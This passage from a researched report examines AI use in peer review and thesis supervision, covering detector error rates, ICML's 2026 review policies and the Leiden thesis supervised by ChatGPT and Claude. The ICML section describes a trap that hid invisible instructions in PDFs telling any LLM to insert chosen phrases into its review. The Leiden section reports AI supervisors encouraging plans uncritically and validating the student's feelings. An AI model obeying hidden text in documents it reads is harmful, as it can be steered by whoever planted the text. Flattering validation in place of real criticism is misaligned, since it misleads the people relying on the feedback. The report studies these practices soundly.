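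Baumann and colleagues also compared review scores with the final decisions on 8,015 ICLR papers. When an accepted and a rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time (counting ties as half) and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This favours the human reviewers, but area chairs saw the scores before deciding, so acceptance is not an independent measure of quality. Authors can also raise AI scores without improving the science. Baumann and colleagues conclude that conferences should not let today's AI systems write reviews, and that even diverse reviews and scores that are hard to manipulate would not be enough to justify full automation.

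Li is mainly concerned about what happens after the review. Journals usually require authors to answer every point, and Li has seen an AI review with more than 30. If each point takes 20 minutes to answer, the authors spend ten hours on a review that saved the reviewer six. AAAI-26 authors could respond to the AI review but did not have to answer it point by point. In rapidPeer, authors never received the AI reviews. Li concludes that no study has tested AI reviews in a realistic cycle of review, reply and revision.

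Better instructions could solve part of this problem. In their tuned prompt, King and Worthington told Claude to begin with the two or three most important issues and not to pad the review. Under their proposal, authors would revise the paper first and then explain only the disagreements that remained. But nobody has tested whether this would save time overall, or whether authors would make needless changes to satisfy the AI.

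A journal could compare AI and human reviewers by randomly assigning manuscripts to one or the other and requiring authors to reply in full to either kind of review. Specialists who did not know which papers had AI reviewers would then compare the final versions and look for remaining errors. The journal would also need to record the hours that authors, reviewers and editors spent on each paper, since a review that takes little effort to produce can create a lot of work for everyone else.

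### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, better known as NeurIPS, set up a randomized experiment for its 2026 reviews. For each paper, it assigned participating reviewers to one of three conditions:

1. They reviewed the paper without AI assistance.
2. They could talk to an LLM on the conference's reviewing website, with little guidance on how to use it.
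3. They could use the same LLM with more structured guidance.

Only reviewers who volunteered took part, and they received only papers whose authors had also agreed. Area chairs assess the finished reviews without knowing which experimental condition each was written under. The organisers record everything that reviewers type and the LLM outputs, and replace names with random codes. Joydeep Biswas, who also worked on the AAAI-26 pilot, leads the study. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

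The design removes two weaknesses of the AAAI survey by assigning AI access at random and not telling the judges which reviews had AI help. It also resembles the trials of AI tutors in Chile and Maryland, where the effect seemed to depend on how students used the tool. If structured guidance produces better reviews than open-ended access, conferences could improve reviewing by changing a few instructions. But reviewers in the first condition may use another chatbot without saying so, which would shrink the measured differences between the three groups.

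Every review in the experiment still has a human author, so the experiment cannot show whether a conference could manage without human reviewers. The chat records could show how much of the work reviewers hand over to AI, from checking one proof to writing the full review.

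## Records of AI use in live peer review

The volunteers in the NeurIPS experiment agreed to let the organisers record how they used AI. Most reviewers work unobserved, so researchers have to infer from the finished reviews how often an LLM wrote them. When a reviewer has AI do the whole review without disclosing it, AI replaces a person even though the journal or conference never decided that it should.

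### How detectors work and where they fail

Some detectors count words. LLMs use certain words, such as "delve" and "bolster", more often than people do, so researchers can calculate which mixture of typical human and typical LLM vocabulary best fits a text. Other detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell the two apart. Both kinds miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text:

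share flagged = AI share × detection rate + human share × false-positive rate

A detector can accurately estimate how many reviews AI wrote and still be too unreliable for punishing individual reviewers. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of a conference's 10,000 reviews, and a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the human ones. It flags 800 + 180 = 980 reviews, or 9.8% of the total, which is close to the true 10% because the 200 AI reviews it misses nearly cancel out the 180 human reviews it wrongly flags. But anyone who punished the reviewers behind all 980 would punish 180 people for reviews they wrote themselves.

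Researchers can measure a detector's false positives on reviews written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on seven years of ICLR reviews. It flagged 17.4% of the reviews for the 2024 conference, but also 1–2% of those for each conference from 2018 to 2023. They subtracted the average for the earlier years and estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews. This is a lower bound because they did not correct for AI text that GPTZero missed.

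Reviews from before ChatGPT don't help distinguish AI-written reviews from AI-polished ones, because none of them were polished with ChatGPT. The distinction matters because a reviewer whose first language isn't English may have good reason to let an LLM correct the language. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied *Nature* papers) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classified polished human reviews as AI-written. At a large conference, even a low error rate would lead to hundreds of false accusations.

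### How many reviews AI writes

The best-known estimate comes from Pangram Labs, a company that sells an AI detector. In November 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious of wordy feedback on his manuscripts and offered a reward to anyone who would scan the reviews for ICLR 2026. Pangram screened 75,800 reviews in response, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that AI had fully generated 15,899 of them, and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Emi also urges conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, which would benefit Pangram commercially.

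Pangram's detector, EditLens, did not classify any human review from 2022 as fully AI-generated, so ordinary false positives probably explain little of the 21%. Heavily polished reviews could explain more. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, built a rival detector that considers what a review claims as well as its wording. It compares the criticisms in a review with those in several AI reviews of the same paper. Because AI reviewers tend to raise the same points, a review with unusual criticisms probably reflects a person's judgement, even if an LLM rewrote the sentences. The two detectors disagreed sharply about the reviews of some 600 papers from ICLR 2026:

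| | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human judgement, edited by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human-written | 44% | 34% |

Sem-Detect's figures need correcting too. In tests on models not used in its training, it detected only about 65% of AI-generated reviews, and correcting for this would raise its estimate of fully AI-generated reviews from 5% to about 8%. It also misclassified 35% of purely human reviews as AI-edited. If it did the same at ICLR 2026, people wrote about half of the reviews without AI, not 34%. Both detectors' results therefore suggest that AI played some part in roughly half of the reviews. Their estimates of how many were fully AI-generated differ, and any figure between 8% and 24% is plausible.

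The share of peer reviews flagged as AI-generated rose quickly. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and applied it unchanged to later years. At ICLR it flagged almost nothing in 2022 and 2023, 7.3% of reviews in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. In the journal *Nature Communications* it flagged 1.7% in 2024 and 12.3% in 2025. Shen and Wang do not sell a detector, but the AI reviews in their training data came from a single model, DeepSeek, so the classifier may be less accurate on others. The journal figures also come from only about 400 reviews a year. Even so, the increase is far too large to be explained by an error rate that was close to zero before ChatGPT, and it shows that AI use in peer review has spread beyond computer science.

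### Effects on scores and acceptance

Latona and colleagues also tested whether AI-assisted reviews change a paper's chance of acceptance. They first compared reviews of the same paper, so that differences between papers could not affect the result. Scores in AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews on ICLR's ten-point scale. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher in 53.4% of cases.

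They then matched papers in pairs. For example, if one paper received a 6 and a 5 from human reviewers and an 8 from a reviewer who used AI, its partner had to have three human reviews, with scores of 6, 5 and any third number. If several papers qualified, Latona and colleagues chose the one whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content. Across about 2,600 pairs, ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often. Among borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, and ICLR accepted 73.6% of those with only human reviews.

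If AI caused the whole difference, about 80 of the roughly 2,260 papers the conference accepted got in because of it. That is a small share, but which authors benefited was a matter of luck, which explains the "lottery" in the title. However, the matching cannot rule out differences between reviewers. Reviewers who are short of time may be more likely to use AI and also more likely to recommend accepting a paper without close scrutiny, whether or not they use AI.

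Authors use AI too, so AI reviewers might favour AI-written papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 seem to support the suspicion:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
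|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Sharma and colleagues compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same papers. The AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.24 points higher and AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher, but the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers, whether human-written or AI-assisted, and the AI-assisted papers were weaker on average. If another reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviewers scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviewers did, but the two groups scored strong papers about the same. The study includes few AI-assisted papers at each level of quality, so it could have missed a modest preference for them among AI-assisted reviewers.

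The leniency seems to come partly from the software. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, review papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found that the newer GPT-5 ranked papers more like human reviewers did, but still gave an average score of 6.8, compared with the humans' 4.3. Reviewers who use AI give scores much closer to other reviewers' scores than the LLMs do, so many of them must be overruling the LLM or using it only for the prose.

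Area chairs also use AI. At ICLR 2025, up to 49% of their summaries and recommendations contained substantial LLM text. Papers with such a summary had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than others with similar scores. The chairs were probably not just following the LLM's advice. When GPT-4o was given the same reviews for 230 papers, it recommended accepting only 19%, while the conference accepted 47%.

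### ICML 2026 and the 497 rejected papers

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Its 2026 rules set out two policies. The conservative policy (Policy A) prohibited LLMs at every stage, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as spelling checkers. The permissive policy (Policy B) let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish their text, but not to summarize the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, or draft a review.

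Authors could insist on Policy A, and did so for 29% of papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred Policy A, 34% preferred Policy B and half would accept either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the chairs did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B. Reviewers who worked under Policy A had explicitly agreed to its ban.

The chairs then set a trap that did not depend on an AI detector:

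1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the finished reviews for the phrases assigned to each paper.
4. A person checked every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that at least one of the Policy A reviews would contain both phrases by accident. The method thus avoids the false accusations that make ordinary detectors unsuitable as a basis for punishment.

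ICML's check caught 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review in return for submitting their own work. ICML rejected all 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of submissions, without finishing the papers' review. The chairs deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 people who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews. Area chairs then had to look for replacements. The rejections also affected co-authors, who may not have known what the reviewer had done.

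The 795 reviews, about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under Policy A, are a lower bound on violations. Most leading LLMs followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so the trap would have missed some reviewers who pasted in the LLM's output unchanged. It could not catch anyone who rewrote the output, removed the instruction or described the paper to a chatbot without uploading the file. The trap was also publicly known for almost the entire review period. Reviewers under Policy A had promised not to use AI, and many of them could have asked for the permissive policy instead.

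Kim and colleagues report that the same check flagged 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews under Policy B. ICML did not punish those reviewers, although pasting in an AI review broke Policy B too. Kim and colleagues also ran samples of reviews through Pangram's detector, which classified only 52% as human-written under the ban and 37% under Policy B. Some of the other reviews under the ban may have been false positives, or reviews corrected with an AI spelling checker. But in an anonymous survey that excluded the reviewers ICML had caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. The true rate of violations was probably many times the 1.5% that the chairs could prove.

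ICML also ran a randomized trial of the two policies. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted Policy B, the chairs moved a random tenth to Policy A. ICML accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were almost identical (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6). Reviews were about 7% longer under Policy B, the permissive policy. Area chairs rated them slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved the difference.

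This seems to contradict Latona and colleagues, but the trial compared rules, not actual use of AI. In a second comparison, which randomly assigned reviewers to the two policies, the share of human-written reviews was 48.2% under the ban and 35.4% without it. The ban therefore changed only about 13 reviews in 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores extends up to 0.071 points, so the effect on the reviews that did change could be as large as

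0.071 ÷ 0.128 ≈ 0.55 points

on a six-point scale. An effect of the size that Latona and colleagues found would fit easily within this range. For a conference choosing its rules, though, the trial's result is more useful than theirs. Banning AI made almost no difference to which papers ICML accepted, and enforcing the ban cost 497 papers their place in the process.

### What journals, conferences and funders allow

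ICLR has chosen disclosure over a ban. For its 2026 conference, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to flag suspicious papers and reviews, and would punish someone only if an area chair or a more senior colleague found concrete evidence, such as invented references. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited AI assistance, though the organisers say they are "much more interested in your unedited thoughts". A reviewer who uses an LLM must also submit their own original assessment and everything they typed into the LLM. The organisers can reject all of the reviewer's own papers if the final review differs too much from the original assessment.

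ICLR's rule is meant to separate reviewers who polish a review with AI from those who delegate it, the distinction detectors are worst at making. But a dishonest reviewer can also ask an LLM for a rough, badly spelled "original". ICLR forbids this but would have trouble proving it. NeurIPS has direct records of AI use, though only from the volunteers in its 2026 experiment.

In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 63 leading AI conferences and 48 of the most cited medical journals:

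| Policy on AI use by reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Official AI reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

The two exceptions in the last row are AAAI's 2026 conference and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. Where the rules allow some use, AI conferences mostly permit help with language, while 15 of the 18 medical journals forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. Confidentiality matters more for medical manuscripts, which can contain unpublished trial results, than for AI papers, many of which are already public as preprints when reviewers receive them.

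Funders restricted reviewers' use of AI early on to protect confidential grant proposals. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. In 2024, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, told its assessors not to use generative AI.

Written rules are a poor guide to behaviour. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' policies for authors have not produced reliable disclosure or restrained AI-assisted writing. A ban on AI use by reviewers is even harder to enforce at a journal that keeps its reviews confidential, because outsiders cannot check them as they did at ICLR. Many ICML reviewers were also authors there, so the conference could reject the papers of those who broke its rules.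 Medical journals usually cannot penalise volunteer reviewers in this way, and their editors may hesitate to offend people they will need again.

### Why reviewing falls behind

Reviewers at ICLR 2026 had to assess an average of five papers in two weeks, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*. At six hours per paper, that is 30 hours of unpaid work on top of a normal job. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and those to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, from 3,182 to 6,730. Submissions to AAAI doubled to nearly 29,000 for 2026, Verma reports.

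AI is not the only cause of the growth in submissions. Before ChatGPT existed, ICLR submissions were already growing by about 38% a year, from 1,007 for the 2018 conference to 4,955 for the 2023 conference. They then grew by about 58% a year, to 19,490 for 2026. Many of the new papers do contain AI text. NeurIPS (2026) found that 28.2% of the 969 submissions to its position paper track got the maximum score on Pangram's detector. That score indicates substantial AI use in many parts of a paper, but doesn't mean that AI wrote all of it.

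The effect on reviewers depends on whether AI speeds up writing more than judging. Suppose a researcher writes four papers a year, and each needs three reviews of six hours. To put back as much reviewing as those papers use up, the researcher has to review for

4 papers × 3 reviews × 6 hours = 72 hours a year

Now suppose AI doubles the speed of writing but makes reviewing only 25% faster, so that a review takes 4.8 hours:

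8 papers × 3 reviews × 4.8 hours ≈ 115 hours a year

The load has risen by 60%, even though every review takes less time. If the researcher still spends only 72 hours, that covers 15 of the 24 reviews needed, or fewer than two per paper. In general,

change in reviewing load = speed-up in writing ÷ speed-up in reviewing

Rejection adds to the reviewing load, because many rejected papers go to another venue, where they need new reviewers. A conference like ICML rejects about three quarters of its submissions.

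A reviewer with too many papers can have an LLM write a whole review in minutes, so a ban on AI reviews is hardest to maintain when submissions are rising fastest. Someone still has to check the review, though, and the economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, argues that doing this properly takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. If so, AI reviews move the work to the area chair without reducing it. Imas also expects AI reviews to crowd out human ones within a few rounds because they are much easier to produce.

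Conferences can also recruit more reviewers. AAAI's committee grew even faster than its submissions, so it had about a third fewer papers per member than the year before. But if a committee triples in a year, at least two thirds of its members did not serve on the previous one. Some of the newcomers will have reviewed elsewhere, but many are probably doctoral students. These students get practice that AI might otherwise take away, though they have few experienced colleagues to learn from. Requiring authors to review, as ICML does, helps only if submissions grow because there are more authors, not because each author writes more papers.

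That seems to be happening at arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review after volunteer moderators do a basic check. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) writes that such sites are seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in two years. Staff and moderators received almost 9,000 support tickets in that last month.

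On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. It still received about 42,000 papers that month, a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns. The record could have happened without this, because the cap allows each person 24 papers a year, far more than most researchers write even with AI. If the cap held, at least 21,000 different people submitted papers in October, and the cap does not affect an author who goes from two papers a year to four.

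## Thesis supervision: one AI-supervised thesis, interviews and trials of draft feedback

The evidence on AI in thesis supervision is much thinner than the evidence on teaching or peer review. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial in which AI supervised some theses and people supervised others. Such a trial would be slow because a thesis takes months or years, and hard to score because students write on different questions. The direct evidence consists of one master's thesis written under AI supervision, interviews with about 40 students and supervisors, and a few academics' reflections on their own experience. Studies of AI feedback on drafts are much larger, but most of the drafts were not theses.

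### A master's thesis supervised by ChatGPT and Claude

In 2025 Alicia Cai, a master's student in media technology at Leiden University, wanted to write her thesis about nail biting, a habit of hers. Within two weeks she had used ChatGPT to come up with ten possible topics. Her supervisor, the Leiden professor Bas Haring, recalls in *First student fully supervised by AI* that he began to doubt his usefulness, listed a supervisor's tasks, and suggested that she hand all of them over to AI.

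From 13 April until her defence that summer, Cai took advice on the thesis only from AI, mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Haring stayed formally responsible and could read a logbook that she updated about every two weeks. Either of them could stop the experiment. According to Leiden University's *Experiment*, he also treated her to a weekly lunch with a fellow student or lecturer, because many students find writing a thesis lonely. The title page names Haring as first supervisor and "Claude and ChatGPT" as second. The thesis received an 8.5 on the Dutch scale of 1 to 10.

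In *Supervised by the Machine*, Cai (2025) divides the practical side of supervision into seven tasks: choosing a topic, reviewing the literature, developing a method, writing, coding, keeping to a timetable and rehearsing the defence. She also assessed how well the AI criticised her work and supported her emotionally. She left out introducing a student to other researchers because she thought AI could not do it. She and Haring had agreed on the topic and a rough method before the handover, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether AI can help a student choose a research problem.

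The AI was most useful for technical work. Cai had never used deep learning, but with Claude's help she built a program that classified photographs of fingernails as bitten or not. Its best version was right 89.7% of the time. It would probably do worse on new photographs, because she had only 367 images and tuned the program on the same images she used to measure its accuracy. An expert would probably have insisted on testing it on separate images. But Haring could not have given her technical help himself. In a margin note in the thesis, he admits that his programming skills "are from the past". The AI also found recent papers and improved her academic English.

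Its main failure on content was a lack of criticism. Cai considered two ways of detecting bitten nails, and the AI encouraged both without checking whether she had time for them. When one produced promising early results, the AI replied enthusiastically. Cai herself thought of testing that program on new photographs, where it performed badly, and she later abandoned it. She also had two LLMs classify her 262 exchanges with Claude about code, and they classified fewer than 3% as giving guidance on the direction of the research.

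The AI was also poor at keeping her on schedule. She agreed with Claude to report her progress every Tuesday, but stopped after a few weeks. The logbook worked better. Haring never discussed its contents with her, but she knew he was reading it.

ChatGPT was always available to reassure Cai, and the two LLMs classified more than 90% of 473 personal exchanges as validating her feelings. She found this helpful but "mediocre" compared with the support of a supervisor who cares, and she sometimes felt isolated. She interprets the hope and confidence in these conversations as evidence that the support worked, but she did not compare her mood before and after them. Haring asks in the margin whether she means that the tool provided the hope.

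The case shows that one motivated student could finish a good technical thesis with very little human advice. It does not show whether she would have done better with Haring as her supervisor, and she was assessing an experiment she wanted to succeed. LLMs are unusually good at coding, so a student doing laboratory work would probably have got less help. Suzan Verberne, who chairs the board of examiners, told Leiden University that this kind of supervision requires a high-achieving and very independent student. Haring says he did not mean to suggest that AI could supervise every student for a whole project.

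The finding about criticism may already be out of date, because former editors in King and Worthington's experiment usually preferred a newer Claude model's reviews to those of paid experts. But that model had instructions to review a manuscript. A student with an AI supervisor has to keep asking for criticism, which Cai thought would be difficult to do consistently, whereas a good human supervisor objects to a weak plan without being asked.

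### What students and supervisors tell each other

Caillaud and Skec (2024) interviewed 11 supervisors in five European countries for *Supervision of Design PhD Students in an Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. About half admitted they did not closely follow how their doctoral students used AI. Some did not understand the tools well enough to recognise misuse, and others wanted to leave students their independence. All 11 thought supervisors needed to learn more about AI.

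*Generative AI and PhD Supervision* (Harding and Boyd, 2024), a study from construction management, describes AI as a "covert third wheel" in the relationship between supervisor and student. Harding and Boyd interviewed six supervisors and five doctoral researchers at British universities. None of the five researchers had considered discussing AI openly with their supervisors. The supervisors trusted their students' integrity, which usually meant trusting them not to use AI. The study also draws on a diary that one researcher kept during six months of using ChatGPT. The diarist turned to ChatGPT because supervisors were busy and uncommunicative, and liked being able to explore methods without the supervisors knowing. The journal version, *Generative AI* (Boyd and Harding, 2025), adds that students also use AI as a substitute for emotional support, and that universities have given this little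 thought.

*The impacts and tensions of generative AI* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2023 with 20 doctoral students at an Australian university, all early users of ChatGPT. The students described 11 of their supervisors as cautious about AI or opposed to it, and some students therefore used it secretly. Seven said they now turned to ChatGPT more often for help. This was most common among students who already got on badly with their supervisors, including one who had been called dumb by their supervisor. But four students wanted to see their supervisors more often, because their research was moving faster and they had more to discuss. If that is common, AI could increase the demand for supervisors' time.

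For *Generative AI as a 'Precipitant' of Challenges in Doctoral Supervision* (2026), Angelov, Morini and colleagues, four supervisors in the United Kingdom and South Africa, recorded discussions of their own experience over nearly three months. Israel Kariyana asks students to explain what they have handed in, and some struggle to do so. Nompilo Tshuma worries that most AI tools help students produce a text without developing the abilities it should demonstrate. The four disagree about whether supervisors should teach students to use AI. Luca Morini compares AI to a microwave, which saves a doctoral student time but which a supervisor does not need to teach them to use.

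These studies agree that AI is useful for language, literature searches and quick feedback, and that students still need people for judgement and for a way into the research community. Most of the people interviewed also wanted clearer rules. The samples are too small to show how common any of these views are, and supervisors have an interest in believing that AI cannot replace them. The interviews also date from 2023 and early 2024, when AI models were much weaker.

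A larger study supports the finding about secrecy. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. It detected AI writing in 29% of those filed in 2026, while fewer than 5% disclosed any use of AI.

### Feedback on drafts

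Researchers have measured draft feedback better than any other part of supervision. The largest programme for authors ran before the ICML 2026 conference deadline. Between 14 and 26 January, authors could send a draft to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, and only they saw the results. The tool divides a paper into parts, such as theory and experiments, and gives the harder parts more computing time. LLMs check each part separately, then another LLM combines their reports and searches the web to identify references that do not exist.

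Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the tool commented on about 4,500 papers and took about 30 minutes on average. In a survey with 869 responses, 73.3% rated the feedback as very or mostly helpful and 92.1% said they would use the tool again. Among authors whose papers included theory, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Of those whose papers had experimental results, 31% said they had run new experiments because of the feedback.

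Few supervisors can return detailed comments on a draft in half an hour. But Google researchers and the conference's own chairs wrote the retrospective, and the survey had at most one response for every five papers. If none of the authors who didn't respond ran new experiments, the share of papers with them would be about 6%, not 31%.

The published ratings also conflict. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90.7% of 733 ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the other published figure is 73.3% of 869. Leaving out some of the 869 responses cannot explain the higher figure, because it represents more people (about 665) than the lower one (about 637). The higher figure may include people who gave a milder answer, so the lower one is safer.

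Only 64.8% of the same respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The tool sometimes wrongly reported that a proof was incorrect. An experienced author may be able to dismiss such a comment in minutes, but a doctoral student could spend a week on it or give up a sound argument. The technology is improving, though. A version built on a newer model found 26 of the 29 known errors in a set of 26 mathematics and computer science papers, while a single prompt to that model found 16. NeurIPS has since offered the tool to its authors, and Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues announced the same for ICLR 2027 in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*.

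Authors at ICML chose to use the tool, so their answers cannot show what they would have done without it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, avoided this problem with a randomized experiment on 31,020 arXiv preprints. In 2024 they emailed authors AI feedback on about half of the papers and sent nothing for the rest. Over the next month, papers in the feedback group averaged 0.044 revisions, compared with 0.039 for the others. The relative increase was about 13%, but that is only one extra revision for every 200 papers. Nobody had asked for the feedback, and many authors probably never opened it. Some may have revised only because the email reminded them of the paper. The experiment did not measure whether the revised papers were better.

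The two trials closest to ordinary supervision used student essays. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) covers 354 students in an introductory economics course. TAs commented on essays either by themselves or with AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or dismiss. Students revised their essays better when the TAs had AI suggestions, and the gains were larger when the TAs adopted more of them. The other trial compared a teacher's feedback with AI feedback among 70 graduate students, and its title gives the result: *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*. One possible explanation is that students take a comment more seriously when a person has endorsed it. Cai's experience with the logbook fits this explanation, although neither essay trial tested it directly.

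### Supervisors who check the AI's advice

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) proposes letting doctoral students use AI freely while their supervisors check its advice before the students build on it. The supervisor would oversee what AI contributes to the project, and the student would have to understand and defend it. A record would show which contributions came from AI and link each claim to its sources, assumptions, tests and revisions. In meetings, the supervisor and student could then discuss how the claims depend on one another without going through the whole conversation with the AI.

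In the Leiden case, a supervisor with such a record would have seen the promising early results and could have asked for a test on new photographs. The record also saves time. Reading all 262 of Cai's exchanges about code, at two minutes each, would take nearly nine hours, while a page listing her main decisions might take ten minutes to read.

*A Design Science Blueprint for an Orchestrated AI Assistant in Doctoral Supervision* (2025) also leaves final decisions to the supervisor, but warns of a "fluency trap", in which polished AI text misleads both student and supervisor into thinking the student has learned something. A neat record could mislead them in the same way, especially if AI helped to write it. The supervisor would still have to ask the student to explain some of the entries without help. Both designs are proposals, and the essay trial with TAs is the closest thing to a test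 of them.

### Advising a student and vouching for one

A correction to a proof is equally useful whether it comes from a professor or from software, because the student can check it. A recommendation or a grade is useful only if others trust whoever gave it. The Leiden experiment handed over most of the advice but kept the formal assessment with people:

| Part of supervision | Who did it in the Leiden case | Could better AI replace the person? |
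|---|---|---|
| Finding papers, coding, correcting English | AI | Largely |
| Criticising the plan | AI, poorly | Probably, if the student asks for criticism |
| Keeping the student on schedule | Human supervisor, by reading the logbook | Partly; reminders are easy, but students can ignore them |
| Introducing the student to researchers | Outside the experiment | No, unless researchers come to trust introductions by AI |
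| Confirming that the work is the student's own | Human supervisor, who trusted her | Partly, with records and an oral exam |
| Grading the thesis | Human supervisor and second reader | AI could suggest a grade, but the university has to answer for it |

Supervisors learn much of what they need to vouch for students by advising them. Haring was not worried that AI had written the whole thesis, because he trusted Cai and knew that she could write a better one herself. Teaching in Higher Education's *Nobody ever asked supervisors what they believe. Then AI entered the room* (2026) describes how this trust builds slowly, as drafts go back and forth and students admit to difficulties. If students take their drafts and difficulties to AI instead, the supervisor has less to put in a letter of recommendation.

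Complete records of a student's work with AI could make up for some of this, and might even be better evidence than a professor's memory of a few meetings. But students who knew that an employer or committee would read the records would have a reason to stage them, and would probably stop asking naive questions. The records also cannot show how a student behaves in a laboratory or treats colleagues.

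When a supervisor and a student publish together, the supervisor's name can draw attention to the student's work, and both answer for mistakes. If AI has given most of the advice, the supervisor has a weaker claim to be an author. Supervisors would then lose part of their reward for taking on students, as in the apprenticeship model, even if the student's research had improved.

### Where supervisors are scarce

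The case for AI supervision is strongest where students would otherwise get very little supervision. *Artificial intelligence as a reflexive collaborator in graduate studies supervision* (Brown and Rossouw, 2026) argues that AI can be a "democratising tool" in South Africa, which has too few supervisors and where most students write in an additional language. Brown supervised Rossouw's doctorate, and their study covers 18 months of their own work. Rossouw used ChatGPT and Claude to compare sources, plan sensitive interviews with same-sex families and find weak points in her arguments. She still went to Brown to check how her work fitted into scholarly debates, and she found that plausible AI answers could miss the context of people's lives. Her experience supports using AI alongside a supervisor rather than in place of one.

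The preprint experiment gives some support to the argument about access. Wang and colleagues found clear effects only among authors who were early in their careers, seldom cited or based entirely outside English-speaking countries. Revisions rose by roughly 20% in these groups, which probably had less access to other feedback.

*METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an AI mentor for undergraduates who have no expert to ask. The mentor adjusts its advice to six stages of a project, from having no research idea to submitting a paper. LLM judges preferred its answers to those of GPT-5 on 54% of 90 test prompts, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. Of 50 people who tried it, 90% said they would use it again, but the study did not measure whether anyone became a better researcher. The study also suggests that an ordinary chatbot gives students much of the same help.

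The objection is that a temporary remedy for a shortage could become a permanent, lower standard for poorer universities. Suppose a supervisor has four hours a week for 16 doctoral students, or 15 minutes each, and half of that goes on language and code. If AI takes over that half, the university can keep 16 students and give each of them twice as much time on their argument. Or it can enrol 32 and give each the same time on their argument as before. Angelov and colleagues describe pressure on South African universities to produce more postgraduates, which makes the larger intake tempting. Students at little-known universities also have the most to lose if supervisors stop making introductions, because their university's name helps them less.

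Early American data are consistent with this worry. Gross and colleagues found more AI writing in dissertations from lower-ranked programmes. Within the same programme and year, graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. AI may not be the cause, since students who have already decided to leave academia have less reason to write every chapter themselves. To find out whether AI widens the gap between universities, researchers would need to know how much human supervision each student received, and dissertations don't record that.

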